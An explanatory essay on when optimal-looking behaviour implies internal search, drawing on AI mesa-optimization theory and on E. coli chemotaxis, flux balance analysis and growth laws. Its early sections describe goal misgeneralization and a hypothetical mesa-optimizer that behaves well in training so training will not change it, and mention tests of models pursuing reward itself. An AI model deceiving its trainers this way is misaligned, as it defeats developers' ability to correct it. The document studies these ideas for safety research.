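# When optimal-looking behaviour does and does not imply an internal optimizer

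## What counts as an optimizer, and why behaviour leaves the question open

Optimization means finding the best of a set of options by some measure. Biologists, economists and computer scientists often predict what a system will do by working out the best choice and assuming that the system makes it. Such a prediction can succeed because the system compares alternatives and picks the best, or because an earlier process (evolution, training or human design) selected a rule that works, which the system follows. The difference matters for AI safety because a trained neural network that compares alternatives itself might score them by a measure its developers never chose.

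Two programs can make identical moves in a game even though only one of them searches for its moves. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first program tries each legal move, follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, and picks a move from which it can force a win. The second divides the number of counters by four and takes the remainder. From a pile of eleven, both take three. If the pile is a multiple of four, every move loses against good play, and both take one. Their moves match in every position, and a table listing a move for each pile size could give the same moves. The programs differ only when the rules change. If players may also take four counters at once, the first program, given the new list of legal moves, still plays perfectly, while the second keeps leaving multiples of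 four when it should leave multiples of five.

The first program uses *search*, which means it generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and chooses one. The second uses a *heuristic*, a rule that maps situations to actions without comparing alternatives. The rule works in the conditions that shaped it.

### The structural definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on this difference. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. The *objective* is the quantity by which the system scores its options. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and input-output behaviour alone does not establish this.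 Only the first program in the counter game is an optimizer, although the second wins just as often.

The best-known counterexample to behavioural definitions of an optimizer is a bottle cap. It comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits the idea to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimizes something if that thing reaches a much higher value than it would if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap passes this test, since without it the water would spill or evaporate. Yet the cap is only a rigid object, and the optimizing happened earlier, in its designer's head. In case a cap seems too simple to count, Filan added the example of his liver. It is a complicated organ, his bank balance would suffer badly without it, and it is hard to think of anything it could do that would raise the balance much further. It still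 seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of his income. His later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes genuine optimizers that fail the test. These cases are modelled on thought experiments in moral philosophy in which a backup would bring about the same outcome anyway, so removing the actor changes nothing.

Inferring an objective from behaviour is also difficult. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to serve, and they point out that everything has one. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes the function that equals 1 when the cap does what it does and 0 otherwise. Even a more informative behavioural objective need not correspond to anything inside the system. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional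 level. Its play was clearly directed at winning, but he guessed that the system consisted mostly of heuristics that training had selected because they won games. Observing more matches of the same kind could not have confirmed his guess.

### How training could produce an optimizer

Machine learning always involves at least one optimizer, the training process, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *base optimizer*. It is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on a training objective. The resulting learned algorithm may be just a collection of heuristics. If it searches over options of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from "mesa", proposed as the opposite of "meta"), and the measure by which it scores those options is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever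 happened to produce good scores during training.

An agent's learned goal can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent may navigate just as skilfully as before, but to the wrong place. The core safety worry is that the skill carries over to new conditions and the intended goal does not. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective behaves well during training so that training will not alter it. Researchers now test whether current models pursue one particular substitute goal, the reward signal itself.

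The usual analogy is natural selection, which acts as a base optimizer for reproductive success. In most organisms, such as plants, it has produced only heuristics. In humans it produced brains that plan, but people use them for their own ends, and some choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy as evocative and warn that it will not survive close scrutiny.

Why would training produce search at all, when heuristics are cheaper to run? Their answer is a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. The base optimizer has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the number of bits of search that the learned algorithm does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the number of bits it costs the base optimizer to find an algorithm that can do this. The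 base optimizer must spread the remainder, P − f(x), over all N situations, while the inner search applies in full to whichever situation arises. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. An extra bit of inner search is then worth having as long as it costs the base optimizer fewer than N bits to supply. In a uniform environment heuristics win, and in a sufficiently varied one search does. The weak point is the assumption that training finds the best x. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is already in place. Hubinger and colleagues recognize this obstacle, so the model supports a pull towards search and says little about how often training gives way to it.

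### A swimming bacterium

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is a good test of the definition because it reliably finds food and biologists know a great deal about how it does so. Each cell has six to eight rotating filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". Clockwise rotation separates the bundle, and the cell "tumbles" and ends up facing a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that, when no chemical is guiding the cell, runs last about one second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

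An *E. coli* cell cannot aim. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that it is too small to measure a reliable difference in concentration along its length before random rotation turns it. It relies on memory instead. If the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, the run lasts longer. Otherwise, the cell tumbles sooner. The result is a random walk biased towards food, which biologists call chemotaxis.

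The memory is very short. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, exposed tethered cells to pulses, steps and ramps of chemical and worked out how the cells weight the past. The latest second counts positively, the three seconds before it count negatively, and the cell responds to the difference. Mutants with a defect in methylation, the chemical tagging that resets the receptors, still responded to the latest second but made no such comparison. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, express the signal that guides the cell as

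s(t) = d/dt log c(t)

where c is the concentration at the cell's position. The signal is positive when the cell swims up a gradient and negative when it swims down. A rise in attractant quickly lowers the activity of an enzyme, CheA, and lower activity means fewer tumbles. Over roughly seven seconds the activity creeps back to its old level, so only continued improvement keeps tumbles rare.

Whether the cell's behaviour looks optimal depends on what it is compared with. In a centimetre-long gradient, a typical cell obtains only about 0.01 bits of information per second, and earlier work by the same group found that it climbs at close to the greatest speed that much information allows. But Mattingly and colleagues found that in shallow gradients the cell's signalling captures at most about 1.4 per cent of the information in the molecules that reach its surface. According to Endres, an ideal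 cell that used all of that information would drift only a few times faster. Someone who saw only the first result might think the cell performs a sophisticated calculation, but its chemistry contains none.

The bacterium compares two readings of concentration, one recent and one older, both taken along the single path it has swum. It does not generate several directions, score them and choose the best. A tumble picks the next direction more or less at random, and the cell tests that direction by swimming in it. By the structural definition, the bacterium is not an optimizer, even though it compares readings. It belongs with the plants that Hubinger and colleagues describe as running heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

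Trying directions and staying longer with the good ones is arguably a kind of search, but the definition excludes it because the search isn't internal. This distinction matters in practice because a bacterium has to swim in a bad direction to reject it, which an observer can see under a microscope, whereas a system that compares plans internally can reject or choose one before it does anything observable.

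### Convergence and control

Other definitions classify the bacterium differently. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) considers whole physical systems instead of treating the optimizer as a separate component. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. One example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at the right answer. A tree also qualifies, because it resumes growing after someone cuts off a branch. The bottle cap does not, because it only keeps water where it already is, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

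Flint does not discuss bacteria in these examples, but the definition applies to them. If you turn the cell round or move it a little way off in a dish with a steady gradient of food, it will tend to drift back up the gradient. The cell and dish together are therefore an optimizing system, with no internal search required. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though Flint regards it as a weak case because few kinds of disturbance leave the outcome unchanged. The definition's great advantage is that an experimenter can apply it from outside, by disturbing a system and watching, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish the two programs in the counter game. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the problem, also counts any system with such a basin, but focuses mainly on the narrower class of agents.

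Demski's *Selection vs Control* instead distinguishes between two kinds of process. A selection process can construct any candidate, get feedback on its quality and try again, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every step along it counts. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Thermostats are simple controllers, and plants resemble very complex thermostats. The bacterium is also a controller, because it senses and acts but cannot undo time spent swimming the wrong way. A chess program belongs to both categories, since it must play each real game once but chooses its moves by searching through imagined games.

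Demski objects that Hubinger and colleagues restrict the word "optimizer" to selection, which leaves out controllers that may be powerful. For example, a missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed formulas, without searching. A trained network that worked this way could push hard towards a bad outcome, but it would be less likely to plan a betrayal in advance, which is the danger that most concerns Hubinger and colleagues. The narrower definition is useful for isolating that danger, but it would miss too many unsafe systems if used as a general test of safety.

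### Mixed mechanisms, and how to look inside

Some alignment researchers doubt that a trained network would contain a search program as tidy as the one in the counter game. Many networks pass information through a fixed number of layers, using each layer once per output. A thorough search repeats the same step many times, so the network would need a copy of that step in many layers, which is a poor use of limited space. Training seems more likely to produce an intertwined mix of shortcuts that quickly rule out most options, a brief comparison of the few that remain, and memorized answers for familiar cases. A chess grandmaster with one second to move similarly relies on habits formed by years of careful calculation. If networks work like this, there may be no separate search module, and optimization will come in degrees.

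The argument is weaker for networks that loop, and for language models that write out their reasoning and read it back, because both can repeat a step as many times as the task requires. The question still makes sense for a system that mixes heuristics with search. Hubinger said on AXRP that people rely largely on heuristics and use search to revise them, and he still counts humans as mesa-optimizers, though not central examples. But a mixture makes a yes-or-no verdict harder to reach. The definition was already loose: Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and Filan, reviewing his own essay later, knew of none that would let someone decide by inspecting a system's workings.

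Inspection can also mislead. Filan described to Hubinger a maze program that finds the shortest path. It has a variable named "my_utility" that holds the length of the longest path, and a function named "my_maximizer" that minimizes. Someone who could read only the names would get the program's objective backwards.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with no names to show what each one does. Each unit combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable weights and passes the result on. Training starts from random weights. The training algorithm measures the error on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, often many thousands of times. To study the trained network, researchers record its internal activity, the numbers its units produce for a given input. They then train a *probe*,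 a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from that activity, such as the square a game piece will move to two turns later. They keep probes simple because an elaborate one might compute the answer itself. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers test for use with an *intervention*, in which they change the activity directly, say by replacing the pattern for one future move with the pattern for another, and check whether the network's output changes as predicted.

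## Flux balance analysis: predicting a bacterium's metabolism as if it maximized growth

Biologists measured how *E. coli* swims and then compared it with an ideal swimmer. For its metabolism, they usually calculate the ideal first and then compare it with measurements. Metabolism is the network of chemical reactions, roughly a thousand in a bacterium, that turns nutrients into energy and the material of new cells. The rate at which a reaction runs is its *flux*. The standard way to predict fluxes, *flux balance analysis* (FBA), assumes that the cell grows as well as its chemistry allows and calculates which fluxes would achieve this. FBA is an *optimality model*, which predicts what an organism does by assuming that it maximizes a stated objective under stated constraints. Its predictions are often good, which can suggest that the cell does something like the calculation.

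### The calculation

Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010) set out the method in *What is flux balance analysis?* The modeller begins by listing every known reaction in the organism and arranging the list as a table of numbers, the stoichiometric matrix S. Each row stands for a compound and each column for a reaction. An entry gives the number of units of the compound that one round of the reaction produces, with a minus sign if the reaction consumes it and a zero if it does neither. The unknown fluxes form a list, v. Multiplying S by v gives the net rate at which each compound builds up inside the cell. FBA assumes a steady state, in which nothing builds up or runs out:

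S v = 0

In *Analysis of optimality in natural and perturbed metabolic networks*, Segrè, Vitkup and Church (2002) compare this condition to the rule that the currents flowing into and out of a junction in an electric circuit must balance. They consider the condition a fair approximation because the concentrations of compounds settle within seconds, while a cell needs minutes to change its enzymes by switching genes on or off.

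A realistic network has more reactions than compounds, so many different lists of fluxes satisfy the equation. The modeller narrows them down by setting a lower and an upper bound on each flux. For example, the cell cannot take up more sugar than its measured maximum, and an irreversible reaction cannot run backwards. To pick one list from those that remain, the modeller needs an objective, written as a weighted sum of fluxes:

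Z = c · v

To represent growth, the modeller adds an artificial "biomass reaction" that uses up amino acids, fats and other building blocks in the proportions a new cell needs. Its flux equals the growth rate, so the modeller sets the weights c to 1 for this reaction and 0 for all the others. The last step is linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a weighted sum under such constraints.

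Orth and colleagues model *E. coli* growing on glucose, with glucose uptake capped at 18.5 millimoles per hour per gram of dry cells and oxygen unlimited. The predicted growth rate is 1.65 per hour, so the population doubles about every 25 minutes. Without oxygen, the predicted rate is 0.47 per hour, and the population doubles every hour and a half. Both predictions agree well with experiments.

The method needs no data on how fast individual enzymes work, which is why it scales to whole organisms. In its basic form it also leaves out gene and enzyme regulation, which a real cell uses to set its fluxes. The modeller's computer searches for the best solution using the matrix, the bounds and the objective, whereas the cell's fluxes follow from how much of each enzyme it has and the chemical conditions around those enzymes.

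### A cell with two pathways

A toy example shows how a cell could match the computer's answer without solving the problem. Imagine a cell that takes up at most 10 units of sugar and 30 of oxygen per hour. It can respire sugar, which uses 6 units of oxygen per unit of sugar and yields 0.1 units of biomass. Or it can ferment sugar, which needs no oxygen and yields only 0.02. Its stoichiometric matrix has three rows and five columns:

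| | Sugar uptake | Oxygen uptake | Respiration | Fermentation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Building blocks | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −1 |

Three equations for five fluxes leave two quantities open: the sugar respired, r, and the sugar fermented, f. The problem is then to maximize

growth = 0.1r + 0.02f

subject to r + f ≤ 10 and 6r ≤ 30, with neither quantity below zero. On a graph of r against f, the permitted combinations fill a four-sided shape. Because growth is a weighted sum, its highest value always lies at a corner, so it is enough to check four points. Doing nothing gives 0. Respiring 5 units and fermenting none gives 0.5, fermenting all 10 gives 0.2, and respiring 5 while fermenting the other 5 gives 0.6, the optimum.

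Now suppose that the cell follows a fixed rule: respire until the oxygen runs out, then ferment the rest. It also respires 5 units and ferments 5. The match is no accident of these numbers, as rewriting the growth formula shows:

growth = 0.02(r + f) + 0.08r

The first term is largest when the cell uses all its sugar, and the second when it respires as much as the sugar and oxygen allow. The rule achieves both at once, whatever the limits are. An experimenter could try thousands of combinations of sugar and oxygen and never tell this cell from one that solved the linear programme for each one.

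A *shifted-optimum test* separates them. This experiment changes which action is best and checks whether, how fast and how far behaviour follows. Suppose damage cuts the yield of respiration from 0.1 to 0.01, making fermentation better. The optimum is now to ferment all 10 units, for a growth of 0.2, but the rule still respires 5 and ferments 5, so growth falls to 0.15. Failing the test shows where a rule stops working. Passing is harder to interpret, since a cell might have a second rule for damaged respiration.

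### Growth, yield and the choice of objective

The objective in FBA is narrower than the phrase "maximizing growth" suggests. Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation*, explain why with a simple identity:

growth rate = uptake rate × yield

The modeller has to supply the uptake rate, usually from measurements, so the calculation can raise growth only by raising yield, the amount of biomass the cell makes from each unit of food. A real cell can also take up food faster and waste more of it. *Lactobacillus plantarum*, a bacterium that lives on rotting plants and other rich food, seems to do this. It turns glucose into lactate even when glucose is scarce, although another of its pathways would extract more energy from each molecule. FBA therefore predicts the wrong pathway and overestimates the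 bacterium's growth.

A different objective might fit better. In *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007) tested eleven objectives, each alone and with additional constraints, for 99 combinations in all. They compared the predictions with fluxes estimated inside cells grown under six conditions. Researchers estimate such fluxes by feeding cells glucose that contains a heavy form of carbon. Each pathway rearranges the carbon atoms differently, which leaves a distinct pattern in the amino acids the cell makes.

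No objective gave the best predictions under all six conditions. When glucose was plentiful and the cells had oxygen or nitrate to respire with, the best objective was maximizing the production of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, relative to total flux. This would make sense for a cell that benefits from producing energy with fewer enzymes. When food was scarce, maximizing the yield of ATP or biomass worked better, and maximizing ATP relative to total flux had almost no predictive value without extra constraints. When cells had neither oxygen nor nitrate, all the main objectives did about equally well, because the chemistry allowed so few options that this condition was a weak test of them.

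Even a good fit was weak evidence for a particular objective. Maximizing biomass yield could reproduce the acetate that well-fed *E. coli* release, but only if Schuetz and colleagues chose the oxygen limit carefully. Without extra constraints, that objective also left four of the ten measured branch points undetermined, because several sets of fluxes gave the same yield. A modeller who can choose both the objective and the constraints has a good chance of finding some pair that fits. Others instead infer objectives from measured fluxes, as Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016) do in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*.

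In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (2012), Schuetz and four co-authors tried combining objectives. Using 44 measured flux states of *E. coli*, they chose three objectives from 54 candidates: high ATP yield, high biomass yield and low total flux. These compete, so no metabolism can be best at all of them. The best compromises form a Pareto surface, on which improving one objective always worsens another. All 44 flux states lay very close to the surface, far closer than random ones did, but the researchers had picked the three objectives for their fit to those same states. Ten flux states from eight other species also lay near the surface, which is better evidence.

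The cells were consistently a little below the surface. The paper's explanation is that a metabolism perfect for one food would need large changes to use another, while a slightly imperfect one can switch with smaller changes. *Source and regulation of flux variability in Escherichia coli* (San Román, Cancela and Acerenza, 2014) also found, using a model, that a more flexible metabolism requires slower growth. Schuetz and his co-authors tested the explanation on bacteria that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. The population had split into a type that grew fast on glucose but was slow to switch to acetate, and a type that grew more slowly on glucose but switched fast. As predicted, the fast switchers' fluxes on the two foods were more alike than their ancestor's. The hypothesis made no prediction about the slow switchers.

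All of this describes cells whose ancestors had a long time to adapt. To find out whether cells calculate good fluxes or inherit them, researchers need to test cells in a situation their ancestors did not face, where different fluxes are optimal.

### Glycerol

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) did this in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution to achieve in silico predicted optimal growth*. They grew a laboratory strain on five foods and measured how fast it grew and took up food and oxygen. They used an existing FBA model, without adjusting it to the new data, to calculate the ratio of oxygen to food that would give the highest yield. This ratio forms a "line of optimality" on a plot of oxygen uptake against food uptake. In the toy example, the ratio would be 6 units of oxygen per unit of sugar.

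Cells grown on malate were on the line from the start and stayed there through 500 generations in the laboratory. Their growth rate rose by about a fifth over that time because they took up more malate and more oxygen. Cells on acetate and succinate behaved in much the same way. These results fit the model, but we can learn little from them about how the cells first reached the line.

Cells given only glycerol fell well off the line and grew more slowly than the model's predicted maximum. Ibarra and colleagues suggest that the strain had probably never had to compete on glycerol alone before. They kept the population growing by repeatedly moving some of the cells to fresh glycerol before the food ran out. Over 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, so the doubling time fell from three hours to an hour and a quarter. The fluxes gradually moved onto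 the line. A second population took a slightly different path to nearly the same place, and a third, kept at a warmer temperature, also evolved to match the model. The first two populations did not change further over another 300 generations.

FBA correctly predicted how much oxygen the evolved cells would use with the glycerol they took up and how much growth they would get from it. It did not fully predict their final growth rate, because it cannot calculate how fast they will take up glycerol.

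Glucose was the exception. Growth rose by 17 or 18 per cent, but the cells moved further from the line and released acetate as waste. Goel, Wortel and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic shifts*, treat this as a case in which evolution did not maximize yield. Ibarra and colleagues emphasize that growth was still as high as the model allows for the amounts of glucose and oxygen the cells took up. Both are correct. In the toy example, the cell with 30 units of oxygen also grows as fast as its supplies permit, though it would grow more per unit of sugar with 60. Whether the cells grown on glucose count as optimal depends on whether their oxygen uptake is a constraint or something evolution could have improved.

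*The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues, 2013) later summarized the experiment as a success on five of six substrates. The original paper names only five substrates, so the count of six may treat glycerol at two temperatures as two cases.

*Lactobacillus plantarum* gives a similar result. Teusink and colleagues gave it glycerol as its main food, and at first it barely grew. After about 500 generations it was growing more than ten times as fast, and its fluxes were close to those that FBA predicted. To their surprise it still made mostly lactate, but this was now the efficient choice because it took up so little oxygen. The researchers had to adjust the model in two ways to get this agreement. They blocked a much more productive cycle of reactions that the original model predicted but the bacterium did not use. They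 also raised the model's estimate of the energy a cell needs to stay alive until the predicted growth rate matched the measured one. So the evolved bacterium was optimal among the options left in the model, but a better option may have existed outside it.

### Deleting a gene

Removing a gene also moves the optimum, far more abruptly than a change of food does. If the gene codes for the enzyme behind a reaction, the modeller sets that reaction's flux to zero and solves the linear programme again to find the best metabolism available to the damaged cell. Segrè and colleagues doubted that a real cell would adopt this metabolism, because evolution had shaped the regulation of the intact cell and a new laboratory mutant has had no time to evolve its own.

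They proposed that the mutant instead changes as little as it can. Their method, *minimization of metabolic adjustment* (MOMA), keeps the constraints of FBA and drops the growth objective. If w is the list of fluxes in the intact cell and x a possible list for the mutant, MOMA looks for the x with the smallest distance

D(w, x) = √ Σ (wᵢ − xᵢ)²

In the toy example, the intact cell respires 5 units of sugar and ferments 5. If respiration is deleted, FBA predicts that the cell will ferment all 10 units and grow at 0.2. If distance is measured over only the two pathways, MOMA predicts that the cell will keep fermenting 5 units, leave the rest of its sugar allowance unused and grow at 0.1.

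The two methods gave sharply different predictions about three genes for enzymes that break down sugar. FBA predicted that *E. coli* could lose any one of them and still grow on glucose. MOMA predicted that it could not, as experiments had already shown. Without *tpiA*, one of the three genes, the FBA solution sends much more sugar through a detour called the pentose phosphate pathway, for which the cell has the enzymes. In the MOMA solution, the cell uses the detour no more than before, production of the amino acid serine drops to zero, and growth stops.

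Segrè and colleagues also compared predictions with measured fluxes for a strain without pyruvate kinase, another enzyme of sugar breakdown. For the intact strain, the correlation between FBA's predictions and the measurements was between 0.78 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. For the mutant on scarce glucose, FBA's correlation fell to −0.06, while MOMA's was 0.56. With more glucose, FBA reached 0.77 and MOMA 0.94. When nitrogen was scarce, FBA had the higher correlation, 0.86 against 0.73, but the difference was not statistically significant. In all three conditions, MOMA better predicted how the fluxes changed from the intact strain to the mutant.

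MOMA is also an optimization, in which a computer searches for the smallest distance between the bacterium's old metabolism and its new one. The bacterium can match the prediction without measuring that distance, by keeping its old regulation and letting the chemistry settle around the missing reaction. MOMA's success is a warning about FBA, because it shows that an optimization can accurately describe a cell that is simply slow to change.

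*Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (2004) reports that strains with one deleted gene evolved to grow 87 per cent faster on average. The model correctly predicted the final growth rate in 39 of 50 strains. But according to *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding*, FBA missed two thirds of the interactions that experimenters had observed between pairs of deleted genes in yeast. Models with further constraints can predict internal fluxes well, and *Accurate prediction of flux distributions compatible with metabolite concentration effects* reports an average correlation of 0.85 across seventeen *E. coli* knockout strains.

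### Selection did the searching

Segrè and colleagues left open whether a damaged cell needs evolution to reach its new optimum or could reach it by gradually adjusting its genes' activity. The glycerol experiments favour evolution. A cell can change its enzymes within minutes or hours, so if an individual *E. coli* compared possible metabolisms, it would have had ample time to find a better one on the first day, but the population took weeks. Faster growth did not require new enzymes, since researchers can speed up growth on glycerol by changing the level of cAMP, a signalling molecule.

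Selection in a flask works quickly enough to account for the improvement. If the population grows at 0.23 per hour and one cell in a million has a mutation that makes it grow 10 per cent faster, the ratio of its descendants to the other cells rises by a factor of about 1.7 every day. After about 25 days, the descendants make up half the population. Neither the experimenter nor the cell needs to identify the mutation, because each mutant's metabolism differs from its parent's and the variants that reproduce faster become more common.

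Ibarra and colleagues proposed sequencing the evolving cells' DNA as a next step. Teusink and colleagues sequenced part of the DNA of six colonies from their evolved *Lactobacillus* and found the same mutation in all six, in the DNA that controls how actively the cell uses its genes for consuming glycerol. Selection among cells would produce this kind of inherited change. It resembles a programmer changing "divide by four" to "divide by five" in the simpler of the two counter-game programs, which then plays the new game perfectly without doing any searching.

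Selection was the base optimizer here, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the bacterium became an optimizer itself. The record of the first 40 days shows that alternatives were compared through competition between cells, most of which left no descendants. Someone who saw only the evolved strain might credit the cell with finding its nearly ideal fluxes for glycerol.

### Faster growth with slightly worse efficiency

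If natural selection shaped a bacterium's metabolism, it need not have favoured the objective used in the model. Harcombe and colleagues examined this with bacteria from a long-running evolution experiment that Richard Lenski's laboratory began in 1988. Twelve populations of *E. coli* live on glucose, and each day the researchers move one per cent of every population to a fresh flask. These conditions favour cells that grow fast, start growing quickly after the transfer and survive once the glucose is gone, but they do not directly favour cells that use glucose efficiently.

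Harcombe and colleagues took one strain from each of ten populations after 50,000 generations and estimated its fluxes with labelled carbon. Each strain's score was the biomass the model could produce using that strain's division of flux among pathways, as a percentage of what it could produce using the best division. The ancestor scored above 98 per cent. The evolved strains grew 45 per cent faster on average, partly because they took up glucose 18 per cent faster. But their scores fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and nine of the ten scored lower than the ancestor. Yet they made about 20 per cent more dry mass from each gram of glucose. The score covers only the central pathways, and the extra mass may come from changes elsewhere in the cell.

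By contrast, the fluxes of populations grown on lactate, a poor food for *E. coli*, moved towards the FBA prediction. Their ancestor scored only about 80 per cent. After some 900 generations, seven populations had more than doubled their growth rate on average, and their scores had risen by 8 per cent. Among strains with deleted genes, those that lacked one enzyme became more efficient as they evolved, while those that lacked either of two others became less efficient, although growth improved greatly across the group.

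Starting efficiency explains most of the difference. All nine populations that began at roughly 80 to 90 per cent became more efficient, and 13 of the 14 that began at 95 per cent or above became less so. Some of this is arithmetic, since a strain at 98 per cent has little room to rise, and the lactate populations account for much of the correlation. Biology plausibly contributes too, because a wasteful cell can grow faster by wasting less, whereas a cell that wastes almost nothing has more to gain from taking in food faster, even if it becomes slightly less efficient. The prediction also failed with more objectives, as 19 of the 23 populations ended up further from the Pareto surface than their ancestors.

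Selection favoured fast growth on both lactate and glucose, but someone who studied only the lactate populations could have concluded that evolution was maximizing yield. The results from the glucose populations contradict that conclusion. Harcombe and colleagues conclude that FBA can predict how a strain's metabolism works now if the strain is already efficient, or which way it will evolve if it is not, but cannot do both for the same strain.

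## How E. coli divides its protein budget by feedback, and where the rule fails

The *E. coli* that Ibarra and colleagues grew on glycerol took weeks to reach their best growth, because they improved through selection among mutants. On many other foods, a cell adjusts its proteins within hours and grows at close to the fastest rate that any mixture of them would allow. Selection is too slow to explain this. The cell uses a feedback loop, in which the level of a substance inside it controls which proteins it makes, rather than trying out several mixtures and keeping the best.

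### Growth laws

A cell can make only so much protein in an hour, so making more of one kind means making less of another. The main trade-off is between ribosomes and metabolic proteins. Ribosomes build all the cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes, from amino acids. Metabolic proteins take up food and turn it into those amino acids. If a cell has too few ribosomes, amino acids pile up unused, and if it has too many, some ribosomes have no amino acids to work with. The best division depends on the food, since a cell on rich food needs fewer metabolic proteins and can make more ribosomes.

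*E. coli* follows this pattern so regularly that biologists speak of *growth laws*. Mori, Schink and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments*, write the best known of them as

ribosome share = φ₀ + λ/ν

where the ribosome share is the fraction of the cell's protein that belongs to ribosomes and their helper proteins, λ is the growth rate on a given food, ν measures how fast ribosomes can make protein, and φ₀ is a constant. Plotted against growth rate, the shares on different foods fall on a straight line. Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017), in *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, studied a second law, which runs the other way. The faster *E. coli* grows on a food, the less active are its genes for taking up and breaking down sugars and other sources of carbon.

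Such lines may pass through the best division of protein for each food, or they may only reflect how the cell's control mechanism works. In the second case, the cell could follow the law on every food and still grow below its maximum rate on some of them.

### Three strategies and the data

Chure and Cremer (2023), in *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth*, modelled a cell under three strategies for setting the share of its protein that goes to ribosomes. In the first, the cell keeps the same share on every food. In the second, it adjusts the share to keep amino acids plentiful, so its ribosomes always work near top speed. In the third, the share is whatever gives the fastest steady growth. Ribosomes then slow down on poor food, because keeping them fully supplied would take so much metabolic protein that the cell would grow more slowly.

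Chure and Cremer compared the three strategies with measurements from 26 studies of *E. coli* spanning 55 years. The ribosome share rises with growth rate, which rules out the first strategy. Ribosomes work more slowly in slowly growing cells, which rules out the second. The third matches both trends with parameter values taken from the literature, not fitted. Ribosome content departs from the prediction only at growth rates below about 0.5 per hour, where a population needs well over an hour to double. Chure and Cremer attribute this to complications such as protein breakdown and inactive ribosomes. *Methanococcus maripaludis*, a methane-producing archaeon, seems to follow the first strategy instead.

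The comparison is strong evidence against the two losing strategies, but weaker evidence that *E. coli* grows as fast as it can. It shows how ribosome share varies from food to food, but doesn't test whether a cell on any one food would grow faster with a different share.

Chure and Cremer also proposed a circuit that would produce the third strategy. Amino acids reach the ribosome on carrier molecules called tRNA. A tRNA is "charged" when it carries an amino acid and "uncharged" once it has delivered it. If r is the ratio of charged to uncharged tRNA, the circuit sets

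ribosome share = (1 − o) · r/(r + τ)

where o is the share of protein that goes to everything other than ribosomes and metabolism, and τ is the value of r at which the ribosome share reaches half its maximum. When amino acids run short, r falls and the cell makes fewer ribosomes and more metabolic proteins. In simulations the circuit comes very close to the best share across a wide range of foods and of values for τ, so it does not depend on delicate tuning.

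In *E. coli*, the molecule ppGpp (guanosine tetraphosphate) is suited to this job. Cells make it when an uncharged tRNA enters a working ribosome, and it suppresses ribosome production. Measured ppGpp levels vary with growth rate much as the model predicts. With the same parameters, the model also predicts how cells respond to antibiotics that block ribosomes, genes that force them to make useless protein, and sudden improvements in food.

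Zhu and Dai (2019), in *Growth suppression by altered (p)ppGpp levels results from non-optimal resource allocation*, tested the role of ppGpp by raising its level with an overactive version of the enzyme that makes it and lowering it with a fruit-fly enzyme that breaks it down. In a medium without amino acids, both changes slowed growth. Extra ppGpp gave the cells too few ribosomes. As ppGpp fell, ribosomes' share of the cell's protein rose towards 43 per cent, which is roughly all the protein the cell can devote to growth, and the metabolic genes they measured became less and less active.

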